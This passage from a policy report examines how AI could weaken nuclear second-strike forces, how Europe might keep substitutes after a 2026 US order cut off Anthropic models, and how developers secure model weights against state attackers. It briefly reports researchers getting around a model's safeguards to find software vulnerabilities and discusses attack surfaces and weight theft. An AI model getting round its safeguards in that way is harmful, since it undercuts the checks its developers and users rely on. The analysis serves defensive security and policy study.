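| $1 million (tenfold fall) | $1 million | $4 million | $32 million |
| $100,000 (hundredfold fall) | $100,000 | $400,000 | $3.2 million |

Against a $1 million missile, interceptors are cheaper only in the first two cases of the bottom row. The last column somewhat overstates the defence's disadvantage, because a missile with eight warheads would cost more than $1 million, and an interceptor that hit it early enough would stop all eight at once. But the table also leaves out decoys, which usually cost less than the interceptors fired at them.

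Even a tenfold saving looks ambitious on Pimpale's own evidence. In the accounts he uses, from the rocket companies Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research and development makes up 28 to 48% of spending, and administration and sales another 21 to 22%. If AI eliminated these costs but didn't change production costs, total spending would fall only two- or threefold. For a tenfold saving, production costs would also have to fall by 68 to 80%. Pimpale gives some reason to think they could fall a long way. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is facing, can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand. Still, the savings would have to spread through the whole supply chain, and he admits that mass production depends on practical know-how that AI may not be able to provide.

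Pimpale's longer essay gives more realistic prices. He expects the cost of an American ground-based interceptor to fall from $70 million to about $3 million, but thinks an efficient company could already make one for about a quarter of the current price without AI, so AI accounts for roughly a sixfold reduction. Each interceptor sits in a silo that costs about $21 million, and AI would do little to make concrete and manual labour cheaper. The cost of an interceptor with its own silo would fall from $91 million to $24 million, which is less than a fourfold reduction. Pimpale suggests housing several interceptors together to spread the cost of the silo.

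The interceptors in orbit are the most important part of Pimpale's plan. He estimates that 100,000 of them would cost about $20 billion, half of it for launch. The launch estimate assumes that the price of reaching orbit falls from about $1,600 a kilogram to $100, mainly through reusable rockets. At today's price, launching them would cost $160 billion. Most of the interceptors would be in the wrong place at any given moment, so Pimpale estimates that it would take 10,000 to stop one missile and 100,000 to stop ten fired in quick succession from the same submarine. At $200,000 per interceptor, including launch, each extra missile in the salvo would cost the defender $2 billion, a far worse ratio than the one he starts with.

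Pimpale's better argument does not depend on a favourable ratio. If a first strike destroys nearly everything, the defences only have to stop what is left. A country that spends over $800 billion a year on its military could afford $20 billion for those defences, however bad the ratio, and its rival could not exploit the ratio by building missiles that would be destroyed on the ground. The relevant cost is that of adding a missile that would survive, as in McNamara's comparison of Minuteman and Polaris. If a submarine that escaped could fire 20 missiles instead of 10, the attacker would need 200,000 interceptors, costing about $40 billion.

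### Three hundred launchers

In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Winter-Levy and Lalwani made the opposing case that an attacker would need to be close to certain of destroying every submarine, mobile launcher and silo at the same time. Winter-Levy said that one submarine can carry up to 200 warheads, so missing even one would probably rule out any meaningful victory.

A simple calculation shows how demanding this is. If a country has $n$ launchers, and an attacker has a chance $p$ of destroying each of them independently, its chance of destroying them all is

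$$p^n.$$

If an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each of 300 launchers, it has only about a 5% chance of destroying them all. On average, three would survive. To have a 90% chance of destroying all 300, the attacker would need a success rate of about 99.965% per launcher, or one miss in roughly 2,850 attempts.

Missile defence makes the attacker's task much easier. Suppose each launcher holds one missile and the attacker can reliably intercept ten. For a 90% chance that no more than ten launchers survive, it needs a success rate of only about 97.7%, or one miss in 43. This is why Pimpale puts so much weight on interceptors. Submarines are a particular problem for the attacker because a single surviving submarine could carry as many missiles as it can intercept.

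Nuclear strategists have long disagreed about whether an attacker needs complete success. According to Winter-Levy, most academics think that destroying 90% of Russia's or China's weapons would achieve little, because the remaining 10%, or 60 warheads from an arsenal of 600, would still devastate the United States. The American government has long held a different view, known as damage limitation, that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. On this view, even an imperfect first-strike capability makes American threats more believable.

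If Bundy was right that losing even one city would be a catastrophic blunder, the academics have the better argument about whether a leader would start a war. But the damage-limitation view matters more for bargaining. If both governments believe that the United States would lose two cities and China would lose its whole arsenal, China may give way in a crisis where it would otherwise have held firm. A weaker second-strike capability could therefore still prevent an attack but protect its owner less against pressure.

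Winter-Levy and Lalwani also stress that nobody can rehearse a disarming strike. An attacker cannot test its malware on the rival's real command network, because the attempt might look like the start of a war. It would have to use a model of the network, which would only be as accurate as its intelligence about the real one. Lalwani asked whether a president would trust an AI system enough to attack if it gave a location for every Chinese nuclear weapon.

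An attacker could, however, test some parts of a disarming strike in advance. It could follow submarines for months without firing and check its predictions against where they surfaced or docked. The United States was fairly good at tracking Soviet submarines from the 1960s to the 1980s, partly because they were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the Atlantic. That gave American planners evidence about how well they could find submarines, but not about whether they could destroy every submarine, launcher and silo within a few minutes.

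The targets would be hard to destroy even if the attacker knew roughly where they were. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a forum essay, points out that an attacker might need many warheads for each submarine to cover a large area of ocean. That would be especially hard for China, which has only about 600 warheads.

### When failures go together

The calculation for 300 launchers assumes that they fail independently, but launchers can share a weakness, just as one breakthrough in tracking could expose two British submarines at once. Some defenses can also protect many launchers together, since a new type of decoy that fools the attacker's software in one province will probably fool it everywhere.

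Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 90% chance that its tracking system works perfectly and it can destroy all 300 of the defender's launchers, and a 10% chance that the defender has fooled the system and half of them survive. On average, each launcher has a 95% chance of being destroyed. If the launchers' fates were independent, the attacker would have about a one in five million chance of destroying them all. Because their fates depend on the same tracking system, it has a 90% chance. But if the attack fails, 150 launchers survive, compared with about 15 if the failures were independent.

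Correlation therefore gives the attacker a realistic chance of complete success, but it also makes failure much worse and limits how confident the attacker can be. If a president thinks there is a one in ten chance that the whole system is wrong, no improvement in its accuracy against individual launchers can raise the chance of success above 90%. By the deterrence inequality, a 10% chance of retaliation is enough to deter if the loss would be at least nine times the gain. Retaliation by 150 nuclear missiles would usually meet that condition, unless the attacker believed that its own survival was at stake.

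For the country with weaker AI, having different kinds of nuclear forces matters more than having many weapons. Three hundred missile trucks that share a weakness can offer little more protection than one. If submarines, trucks and silos each had a 90% chance of failing completely, but for unrelated reasons, the attacker would have a 73% chance of defeating all three. Another hundred trucks of the same kind might not change that figure, but a fourth independent way of retaliating would lower it to 66%.

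Shared weaknesses can also lie outside the weapons. Submarines, trucks and silos may all receive launch orders through the same software. A flaw in that software could keep all of them from firing, even if every missile survived.

### What the trailing state has to maintain

The country with weaker AI needs to keep enough of its weapons hidden from the enemy. It can do this in ways that need little or no AI, such as nets over roads, dummy launchers, recordings of submarine noise, and trucks that move more often. AI can also help with hiding. The Modern War Institute at West Point suggests that underwater drones could imitate submarines, and that AI could insert false images into a rival's satellite data. In Ukraine, both armies already use decoys that copy the appearance, radar signature and heat of real equipment.

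Hiding mobile launchers works only if they are out of their garrisons when the attack comes. A country that keeps its launchers in known buildings until a crisis begins is relying on warning. Without it, several hundred launchers could be as easy to destroy as parked aircraft. The cheapest improvement for Russia or China might be to keep some launchers dispersed all the time, although that would increase wear, cost and the risk of accidents.

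Warning time also affects whether a country can launch its silo-based missiles before they are destroyed. A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China, but one fired from a submarine near the coast could reach even inland targets in about ten. Pimpale thinks leaders would need at least 15 minutes to assess an attack and respond. If he is right, a country should not count on launching its silo-based missiles before a close-range attack hits them, however good its radar.

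Finally, someone has to be able to give the order to retaliate, or know what to do without one. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that Britain has been destroyed. Russia's Perimeter system can pass the authority to launch to a bunker if nobody can reach the country's leaders, according to Pimpale. Governments also use separate networks with different software, and command bunkers as deep as 700 metres. Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to weaken a command system, though he thinks it might only delay retaliation. An hour's delay could be enough if the attacker can destroy the launchers in that time, but it would achieve little against a submarine that could wait for weeks.

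### How large a gap is tolerable

A trailing state does not have to solve every problem before its rival does. It has to repair each weakness before the rival can combine it with enough others to attack. Winter-Levy compares two speeds: how quickly AI progress turns into military advantage, and how quickly the threatened country adapts. As with breakout time and sabotage, the trailing state has to notice, decide and act before the leader finishes:

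$$N + D + F \le L,$$

where $N$, $D$ and $F$ are the times it needs to notice, decide and field a countermeasure, and $L$ is the time the leader needs to build the new capability.

Pimpale estimates that a missile defence able to cope with a weakened second strike would take three to five years to build. If the trailing state took a year to notice and another to decide, it would have one to three years left. Whether that is enough depends on what it needs to replace:

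| Countermeasure | Time to field |
|---|---|
| Nets and fabric tunnels over roads | Weeks to months |
| Modest changes to a warhead | About ten years |
| A new class of submarine | About 11 years for the first boat |

The two longer times come from *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), written at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. Construction of the first Columbia-class submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and the navy plans to use the class until late in the century. The paper argues that defence planning has relied on weapons construction keeping pace with scientific progress, and that AI will make science advance too quickly for this to continue. Britain had a similar problem with Chevaline, which took so long to build that Moscow's defences stayed ahead of British missiles for years.

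Their evidence also counts against Pimpale's scenario, because it comes from the United States, one of the two countries he thinks could plausibly attempt a disarming strike. A country that needs 11 years to build a submarine may also need many years to fill the oceans with sensors. His scenario depends on AI shortening the leader's schedules much more than the trailing state's. That could happen in design and software, but building rockets and factories and running tests would still take time.

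An AI lead affects the inequality mainly by reducing $L$. If the leader could build its defences in two years instead of four, a rival that spent a year noticing and a year deciding would have no time left to act. A rival that noticed and decided within six months would have a year and a half to act. A government can therefore make up for some of its weakness in AI with good intelligence, quick decisions and spare equipment. Russia might have to, since Pimpale expects it to depend on openly available models several years behind the best.

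The leader can also respond to each countermeasure. Pimpale describes how this might go with mobile launchers. Satellites find the launcher trucks, so the defender covers its roads. The leader then builds satellites that detect exhaust fumes leaking from these tunnels, and the defender has to seal the tunnels or switch to electric trucks. Suppose the defender always needs three months to answer a new sensor, and the leader then needs 24 months to build the next one. The trucks are exposed for three months in every 27, or 11% of the time. If better AI cuts the leader's 24 months to six, they are exposed for a third of the time.

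If submarines were exposed as often as the other force, and at unrelated times, both would be exposed together about 1% of the time in the first case and 11% in the second. Even 1% may be too much, because the leading state can choose when to attack. It would still have to recognise the opportunity, be confident that it was real and act before it closed. The Modern War Institute expects decisive leads in this contest to be short and hard for either country to judge.

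Some improvements would give no warning. Rivals can see a country launch satellites and build interceptors, but they might not notice it training a better model on intelligence it already collects. Winter-Levy thinks such a secret advance could open a larger window for attack. The inequality is then of little use, because $N$ could be longer than the whole contest. The trailing state would need spare protection in place beforehand, based on what its rival might be able to do.

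The tolerable gap depends on a country's nuclear forces and command systems, so it cannot be expressed as a fixed number of months between two countries' best AI models. A country with quiet submarines, several independent command links and launchers it can hide within weeks could be years behind and still deter an attack. A country with the same number of warheads, but in silos at known locations under a single command network, might be in danger from a much smaller lead.

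Generous and colleagues doubt that existing weapons can always be modified to protect them against weaknesses that AI discovers. They think it would be safer to prepare many different ways of retaliating, including some that the United States developed but chose not to deploy, and to keep inventing new ones. Different systems are less likely to all fail together, but Generous and colleagues acknowledge that this approach could set off a destabilising arms race. It would also suit a rich country better than a poor one. Pimpale warns that in a long race the country with better AI would pay less and less for each new weapon, while its rival's costs stayed high.

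A country that cannot afford new weapons can change its procedures instead. It can keep its forces on higher alert, let junior officers order a launch, or fire as soon as its radar detects an attack. These changes take days or weeks, and they make a launch more likely after a real attack, but also after a false alarm. In 1980, President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was a minute away from telephoning Carter about a reported attack by hundreds of Soviet missiles when he learned that the warning was false. If missiles needed only ten minutes to arrive, such a correction might come too late.

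Those dangers give the leader a reason to accept limits on its own advantage. In his article, Pimpale argues that the leading country has no incentive to join a treaty from which only the trailing country would gain. But the leader would also gain if a treaty allowed its rival to take missiles off high alert. In his longer essay, Pimpale is more hopeful about negotiation because war would harm both countries, though he expects the trailing country to have to make painful concessions. He suggests that the leader could put older missile designs or even AI models in escrow, which the rival would receive if the leader broke the agreement. The rival would remain behind, but it would have some assurance that the leader could not use its advantage to disarm it.

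## Europe and other middle powers: the capacity to replace foreign AI

Most countries do not build frontier AI. Their companies and ministries use American models over the internet, so a decision in Washington can cut off their access overnight. Middle powers, which have sizeable economies but no leading AI developer, could aim for one of two main standards, either a good enough replacement for a lost model or a frontier model of their own.

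### The Fable 5 cut-off

On 9 June 2026, the American company Anthropic released two versions of its newest model: Claude Fable 5, with strong safeguards, for general use, and Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for a few trusted partners working on cyber defence. Three days later, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government ordered it to stop all foreign nationals from using either version, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an American official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order.

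The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got around Fable's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company's tests showed that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and adapt). On 26 June, the government allowed Mythos back for a group of American organisations, numbering more than 100 according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after it had disappeared. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department can reimpose the restrictions if circumstances change.

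The legal basis was probably a 2018 law that lets the department privately tell a company that it needs an export licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that officials had often used this power for chip sales to China, but never so broadly. A private letter needs no vote or public notice, so affected countries may get no warning.

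Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears*, argues that the order was a hasty response to a security scare, and that a government could coerce its allies in less self-destructive ways than shutting down its most profitable companies. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, agrees that the allies were not the target but finds this more alarming, because they can lose frontier AI as "mere collateral damage" of American domestic policy. They are probably right about the motive, since American customers lost the models too. Europeans still had reason to fear a repeat. When the EU's most senior digital official went to Washington to join Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on AI supply chains, his main request was guaranteed access to American chips and models, but Reiners says he came home with nothing.

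This cut-off was relatively mild. Anthropic's older models kept working, and customers lost a model they had used for only three days. The episode showed that a government could cut off access, but not how a country would cope if it lost every American model at once.

### AI latency

A month earlier, Ward-Jackson and McBride (2026), in *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe’s AI Strategy*, had proposed a standard for this kind of danger. They think Europe cannot afford to compete at the frontier, citing an estimate of $300 billion and ten years for a fully European set of digital technologies. They recommend "AI latency", the capacity to build or deploy a good-enough system quickly if Europe loses access to foreign ones. The term comes from nuclear strategy, where it describes countries like Japan, which has no nuclear weapons but has the plutonium, industry and expertise to make them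 fairly quickly.

Ward-Jackson and McBride would begin with a coalition of willing countries, each with its own centre of expertise in open models, such as the company Mistral in France. Their strategy has five elements:

1. A permanent programme to adapt open-weight models and to distil them, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. Singapore already does similar work through its SEA-LION programme.
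2. Shared datasets and enough compute on home soil for serious training.
3. People who understand every stage of making a model, from preparing data to testing and deployment.
4. Governments that buy some open-source AI and regularly practise switching between suppliers.
5. An agreed trigger for a rapid build-up, which they compare to Article 5, NATO's mutual defence clause.

They warn that without an agreed trigger, governments would be paralysed just when they needed to act. Their examples include sudden export restrictions and disruptions affecting critical sectors. The Fable order was a sudden export restriction, but a dozen governments would probably not have started a crash programme over it, and the model was available again before they could have hired staff. A workable trigger would need thresholds for how much access a country loses and for how long. For example, the threshold might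 be more than two weeks without any American model above a stated level of performance.

### How soon a substitute must arrive

Ward-Jackson and McBride do not say how quickly is quickly enough. One way to measure latency is to adapt the time test for a trailing nuclear state, leaving out the time to notice, since a cut-off is obvious at once. If a country takes $D$ to decide and $F$ to field a substitute, and an essential service can manage without AI for $M$, the country has enough latency for that service when

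$$D + F \le M.$$

The answer will differ from one service to the next. Suppose that a hospital's scheduling system can manage for three days and a tax office for 60, and that a coalition needs ten days to agree that the trigger has been met. With invented but plausible times, the comparison looks like this:

| Fallback | Time to decide and field it | Hospital (3 days) | Tax office (60 days) |
|---|---|---|---|
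| Tested substitute already on local servers, which staff can switch to themselves | 1 day | In time | In time |
| The same substitute, but staff must wait for the coalition | 11 days | Too late | In time |
| Open-weight model that still needs 45 days of adaptation | 55 days | Too late | In time |
| New model trained from scratch | A year or more | Too late | Too late |

The second row suggests that hospitals and ministries need authority to switch without waiting for the coalition, and that the coalition's trigger should cover only the expensive step of training a new model. The last row shows that the ability to build a model, the closest parallel to Japan's plutonium, does little in the first weeks of a crisis but matters if the cut-off lasts for years.

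A government could measure $F$ and $M$ with drills, turning off the foreign model for a day and recording what stopped working. It would also have to check that the substitute could handle the load. Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* that Europe hosts only about 5% of the world's AI compute, against roughly 75% in the United States. American companies also run many of the data centres in Europe, which might not keep serving European customers in a serious dispute. If the remaining chips could run only half the essential services, the country would need a list of which to run first.

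### The price of near-parity

Leicht thinks good enough may not be enough. If the best systems give their owners a decisive economic and military lead, and the United States cannot be relied on to share them, a middle power needs a frontier model of its own. He works out what that would take. The EU, Canada and Australia would probably form the core of a coalition, since he doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would risk their ties with Washington. Over four years, the project would need about 3 million of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips and 5–6 gigawatts of power. It would cost about $500 billion:

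| Item | Leicht's estimate |
|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | $275–300 billion |
| Payments to limit political opposition, such as energy subsidies | $80 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| Buying parts of existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Temporary compute until the data centres open | $25 billion |
| Energy and grid improvements | $13 billion |
| American AI agents to help write the code | $3 billion |

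Leicht says he is not an expert on chips or data centres and that his figures could be far off, though he thinks they are the right order of magnitude. They also depend on the United States continuing to sell the chips. If all went well, the coalition might deploy a frontier model about two years after the project's launch. He expects the model to help for about three months unless the project can also build a business that pays for the next model. As with other parity standards, the capability required keeps rising. He invites sceptics to read the plan as proof that it would never work, and he predicts that "in the real world, none of this will happen." For now, he favours access deals and closer ties with American developers.

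He is equally dismissive of the cheaper option, a "fast-follower" that stays a few months behind the frontier. If Washington withholds the best models, he argues, a second-best model won't make up for losing them, and if it doesn't, importing them is cheaper than copying them. This leaves out the cases in between, in which access is interrupted for only a few weeks or only for some models. The Fable cut-off was one of those, and the older models that kept working were a reasonable substitute. A fast-follower would serve as insurance, which is most useful when nobody knows which of these cases will occur. Leicht's own project would need that insurance too, because the coalition would spend its first years without a frontier model and dependent on American chips and coding agents.

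### Deterrence or insurance

Ward-Jackson and McBride say that latency provides both resilience and deterrence. It could deter by making a dependent country less likely to give in. Let $B$ be what the supplier's government would gain from a concession, $g$ the chance that it gets one, and $K$ the cost of the business that American companies would lose. A cut-off stops paying when

$$gB \le K.$$

Suppose the concession is worth 100 and the lost business costs 20. If the dependent country has a 50% chance of giving in, the cut-off is worth 30 to the supplier's government on average. If a working substitute lowers that chance to 15%, the cut-off loses 5 on average, so the dependent country can deter it by denial, without threatening anyone.

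There is some evidence that governments reason this way. In 2025, the Trump administration relaxed its controls on selling Nvidia chips to China. Reiners says it did so because the controls would only have handed the market to China's own supplier, Huawei. Leicht accepts that this was a concern but thinks Nvidia's wish for sales mattered more. He also points out the strange implication that the United States might sell chips to its main rival but refuse them to allies that have no supplier like Huawei.

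The calculation assumes that the supplier wants a concession. If Reiners and Leicht are right about the motive for the June 2026 order, the only real cut-off so far, the supplier wanted to keep a model it considered dangerous out of foreign hands. It would have achieved that however well Europe coped, so no amount of latency could have deterred the order. Latency could only have softened the effects.

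Even as insurance, latency fails if small differences in capability decide the outcome. A model that is 90% as good as the best is enough for tasks like translating forms, where nobody is competing against the user. In cyber defence and war, what counts as good enough changes with the opponent's capability. If a bank's substitute model finds 90 of the 100 flaws in its software, an attacker with a better model can exploit the other ten.

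Latency also depends on someone continuing to publish good open-weight models. Nobody can recall a copy that a country has already downloaded, so its services would keep running, but the model would fall further behind newer ones. If a country's fallback was nine months behind the frontier when publication stopped, and the country could not improve it, the gap would be 33 months two years later. Leicht expects copying to get harder too, because followers cannot distil a model that only the American government and a few chosen companies can use. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so European latency partly depends on decisions in Beijing.

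### What the nuclear record shows

In 1977, a senior Yugoslav general, Ivan Kukoč, announced that his country would build nuclear weapons if anyone attacked it, and that whether it had to do so depended "least of all on Yugoslavia." The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann opens *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, a chapter of his 2024 book on countries that could build a bomb but have not, with this story. He describes three ways this capacity might deter an attacker: the attacker may fear that the victim will build a bomb, that it will later use one in revenge, or that it secretly has one already.

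The statistical evidence is divided on whether nuclear latency makes a country safer. In *Reaping Rewards*, Fuhrmann (2024) uses methods designed to separate cause from correlation. He examines how gaining latency changes a country's involvement in fatal military disputes and international crises, as well as foreign policy preferences and American troop deployments. He concludes that latency can make a country safer, though with many obstacles. Mehta and Whitlark, in *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency*, conclude that it "invites coercion without producing deterrence." They measured latency by whether a country had plants for enriching uranium or reprocessing plutonium, and compared it with a range of military and bargaining outcomes. Countries with latency were no less likely to be the target of a military dispute, more likely to face American sanctions, and more likely to start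 disputes themselves.

Part of the disagreement may come from averaging unlike countries. Fuhrmann (2026), in *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?*, says latency works best when a country can make the material for a bomb, can convince others that it isn't already building one, and has a lot at stake. He names Germany, the Netherlands and Japan as well placed. Suppose latency cuts the yearly risk of attack from 4% to 2% for countries like these, but raises it from 4% to 6% for countries that others distrust. A study with equal numbers of both would find no average effect. Countries with dangerous neighbours also have more reason to seek latency, so comparing them with safer countries can make latency look useless even if it helps.

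None of this applies neatly to AI, because a latent nuclear state threatens to acquire a nuclear weapon, whereas a country with AI latency mainly threatens to carry on as before. The nearest parallel to Kukoč's warning would be a threat to build a rival industry and stop buying American AI for good. US allies have used nuclear latency in a similar way. According to War on the Rocks, they raise the possibility of building a bomb in the hope that Washington will strengthen its commitment to them.

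Mehta and Whitlark's warning applies more to Leicht's project than to latency. The United States has little reason to punish Europeans for adapting models that anyone can download. It would have a much stronger reason to block a $500 billion attempt to match its most important technology. Leicht expects it to try, either by stopping chip sales or by offering individual members better terms if they leave.

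### Putting deployment first

Another view, which Ward-Jackson and McBride associate with the economist Luis Garicano, is that Europe should accept its dependence on foreign AI and concentrate on using AI widely. In research cited by Negele and colleagues, Jeffrey Ding found that the countries that gain most from a general-purpose technology are often those that spread it best, whoever invented it. Only 13.5% of EU firms reported using AI in 2024, so Europe has plenty of room to improve. Businesses seem to agree with Garicano. In Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty*, a French researcher says most of them still put adoption and performance ahead of full sovereignty.

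Suppliers can also become competitors. *Europe’s AI Sovereignty Problem Runs Far Deeper Than Frontier Access* (Kaltheuner and Saari, 2026) gives the example of Lovable, a Swedish company worth $6.6 billion that lets people build apps by chatting with an AI. Lovable relies on models from Anthropic and Google, and in April 2026 Anthropic appeared to be adding its own app builder.

Deployment shortens $M$ in the time threshold. A tax office that has used AI for a year can probably go back to its old procedures, but one that has used it for ten may no longer have the staff who knew them. A country that deploys AI quickly therefore needs its substitutes to be ready sooner. That is a reason to require every essential service to have a tested alternative when it first buys a foreign model. Adding one after the service has been built around a single supplier would cost much more.

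### Bargaining through supply chains

Middle powers also control things that American AI companies need. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, South Korea makes specialised memory, and Japan makes other chipmaking equipment. In *How Europe must respond to America’s AI warning shot*, Dada wants these countries to negotiate together, because any one of their advantages is fragile alone. She also wants Europe to raise its share of the world's AI compute to 20% within five years by offering American companies good conditions for data centres in return for firm agreements on access.

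Caffarra (2026), in *'Middle Power Leverage' is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI*, thinks such bargains would leave Europe weaker. She opposes the idea that European manufacturers should open their factories and data to American models and count on a fair share of the profits. She argues that bargaining power depends on having other options, and that a factory has none once it has built its operations around one company's model. She doubts that a contract would help, because contracts do not hold up as circumstances change. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) likewise warns that alignment with a superpower does not guarantee access to the best models in a crisis. Caffarra's argument strongly supports latency, since a tested open-weight substitute is the kind of option she says Europe would lose. It is weaker against Dada's proposal, because a country can host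 a data centre without rebuilding its industry around one model.

Withholding chipmaking equipment would be deterrence by punishment, and it could make up for a substitute that is not quite good enough. In the earlier example, if the dependent country still had a 25% chance of giving in, the supplier's government would gain 5 on average. A 50% chance of retaliation that reduced its payoff by 10 would cancel that gain.

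Carrying out the threat would be harder. Negele and colleagues describe delaying ASML's deliveries or refusing to maintain its machines as extreme scenarios that carry serious legal and political risks and could provoke American retaliation. Much of the immediate damage would fall on chip factories in Taiwan and therefore on their customers, including Europeans. Leicht would use the same leverage more narrowly, to keep Nvidia's chips flowing to his project. He hopes Nvidia would then lobby Washington on the coalition's behalf, but he calls this a highly risky bet, because leverage used to protect the project can't also be used to bargain for access.

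The two sides' threats would also work at very different speeds. Washington took Fable away in an evening, while a chip factory that received no new machines could keep using its old ones for years. A middle power that relied on its supply chains for leverage would need a substitute for the foreign AI to keep its services running until the pressure took effect.

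## Securing AI systems against the most capable attackers

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying for the training or obeying the developer's rules. Retaliation is a poor deterrent against this kind of theft, so developers rely mostly on denial. Their security may have to hold against a foreign intelligence service with a large budget and years to work. Security specialists usually set the standard by naming an attacker and listing the defences that would stop it. In a recent economic model, the standard is instead the point at which an attempt is no longer worthwhile for the attacker.

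### Security levels

In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) proposed five security levels (SL1 to SL5) after interviewing about 30 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. Each level corresponds to a stronger class of attacker:

| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Not specified |
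| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and disgruntled employees | 2 |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state groups, which the top countries can run over 100 times a year | 4 |
| SL5 | The handful of operations that the most capable states treat as top priority | 8 |

The requirements for SL5, the highest level, rise as the best attackers improve, so a data centre that met SL5 last year may meet only SL4 this year, even if nothing in it has changed. Britain's Moscow criterion likewise became harder to meet as Moscow's defences improved. The levels describe attackers' capabilities but not their motives, and RAND did not say which models need which level.

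The number of layers needed rises quickly because the top attackers may know of flaws nobody else has found. If each layer independently has an even chance of stopping an intruder, two layers let through 25% of attempts, four let through about 6% and eight let through 0.4%. Real layers are rarely this independent. RAND counted 38 ways to get at a model's weights, in nine categories, and warned that extra spending on one category does not make up for a gap in another. For example, a company with excellent software security can still lose its model to a bribed employee.

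RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2. Their opinions on SL4 and SL5 ranged from thinking that SL3 measures would stop everyone to thinking that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They therefore agreed least about the security needed against the strongest rival. Public evidence is unlikely to resolve this disagreement, because national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public. In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from the national security agencies.

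### Building towards the highest level

Since then, the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group, has begun turning the top level into a specification. The first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), was published in March 2026 with contributions from security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI. It describes the attacker as equivalent to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, who spend years on the operation and have a budget of up to $1 billion. The group wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. The first draft concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as those involving buildings and chips.

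In the draft, developers train and use their most sensitive models on a network with no outside connections. The weights sit in enclaves inside that network, each in a single building, and hardware limits how much data can leave. This limit is useful because frontier models are large. If the weights take up two terabytes and only ten gigabytes can leave each day, copying them out would take 200 days, even if every other defence had failed.

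This security would be expensive to build and would also restrict how a company works. The limit on outgoing data could make it impossible to train one model across several sites, and the draft calls for a second person to be present whenever someone enters a sensitive area. Thiergart and colleagues don't yet know whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help, or whether anyone can reliably detect training data that an enemy has tampered with. A company that achieved this level of security would also block the milder kinds of sabotage that MAIM depends on.

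Securing a model's weights would not protect the ideas behind them. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the five levels to the techniques and design knowledge that improve AI systems, some of which a person can pass on in a brief conversation. A limit of ten gigabytes a day would not stop that. These insights are spread across code, documents and people's heads, and RAND considers them far harder to contain than weights. A rival with plenty of chips might gain more from a few such insights than from stealing one model, since it would have to steal again when the next version came out.

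### Can a defender find every weakness?

A system's attack surface is the full set of attacks that might work against it. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, first ask whether a defender who keeps testing and repairing can ever cover all of it. With a fixed, finite surface, the answer is yes on three conditions: testing always has some chance of finding each remaining attack, every repair works, and later updates don't undo earlier repairs. If there are $N$ possible attacks and each round of testing has at least a chance $\epsilon$ of finding any given one, the defender can be sure of having covered them all, except for a probability $\delta$, after

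$$t \ge \frac{\ln(N/\delta)}{\epsilon}$$

rounds. With 1,000 attacks and a 1% chance of finding each one per round, 991 rounds give 95% confidence. A million attacks need 1,682 rounds, only about 70% more.

Repairs that block whole families of attacks save much more time than repairs that block one attack each. Suppose each round of testing picks one of 1,000 attacks at random. Fixing all of them one at a time takes about 7,485 rounds on average. If the attacks fall into ten equal families and each repair blocks a whole family, fixing them all takes about 29 rounds on average.

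AI systems rarely stay fixed, however. A longer memory or a new tool gives attackers more options. A defender can therefore eventually block each attack without ever having all of them blocked at once, as when a company fixes ten flaws a week while its new features add ten more. The third condition is also hard to meet, because further training can weaken a model's earlier safeguards.

### The deterrence threshold

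A defender that can't block everything may still be able to make attacking unprofitable. Majumdar and Chavan model this as a race over a single weakness. The defender first commits to a level of security, which the attacker observes before deciding how hard to search. Five quantities matter:

- $m$, the discovery rate, is how quickly the defender finds and removes the weakness before anyone exploits it.
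- $\mu$, the repair rate, is how quickly the defender ends a break-in that has already happened.
- $r$ is how quickly the attacker finds the weakness for each unit of effort.
- $v$ is what the attacker gains for each unit of time that the break-in lasts.
- $c_A$ is what each unit of effort costs the attacker.

An attacker that spends effort $a$ wins the race with probability $ra/(ra+m)$, and its break-in then lasts for $1/\mu$ on average. Its expected profit is

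$$\frac{v}{\mu}\cdot\frac{ra}{ra+m} - c_A a.$$

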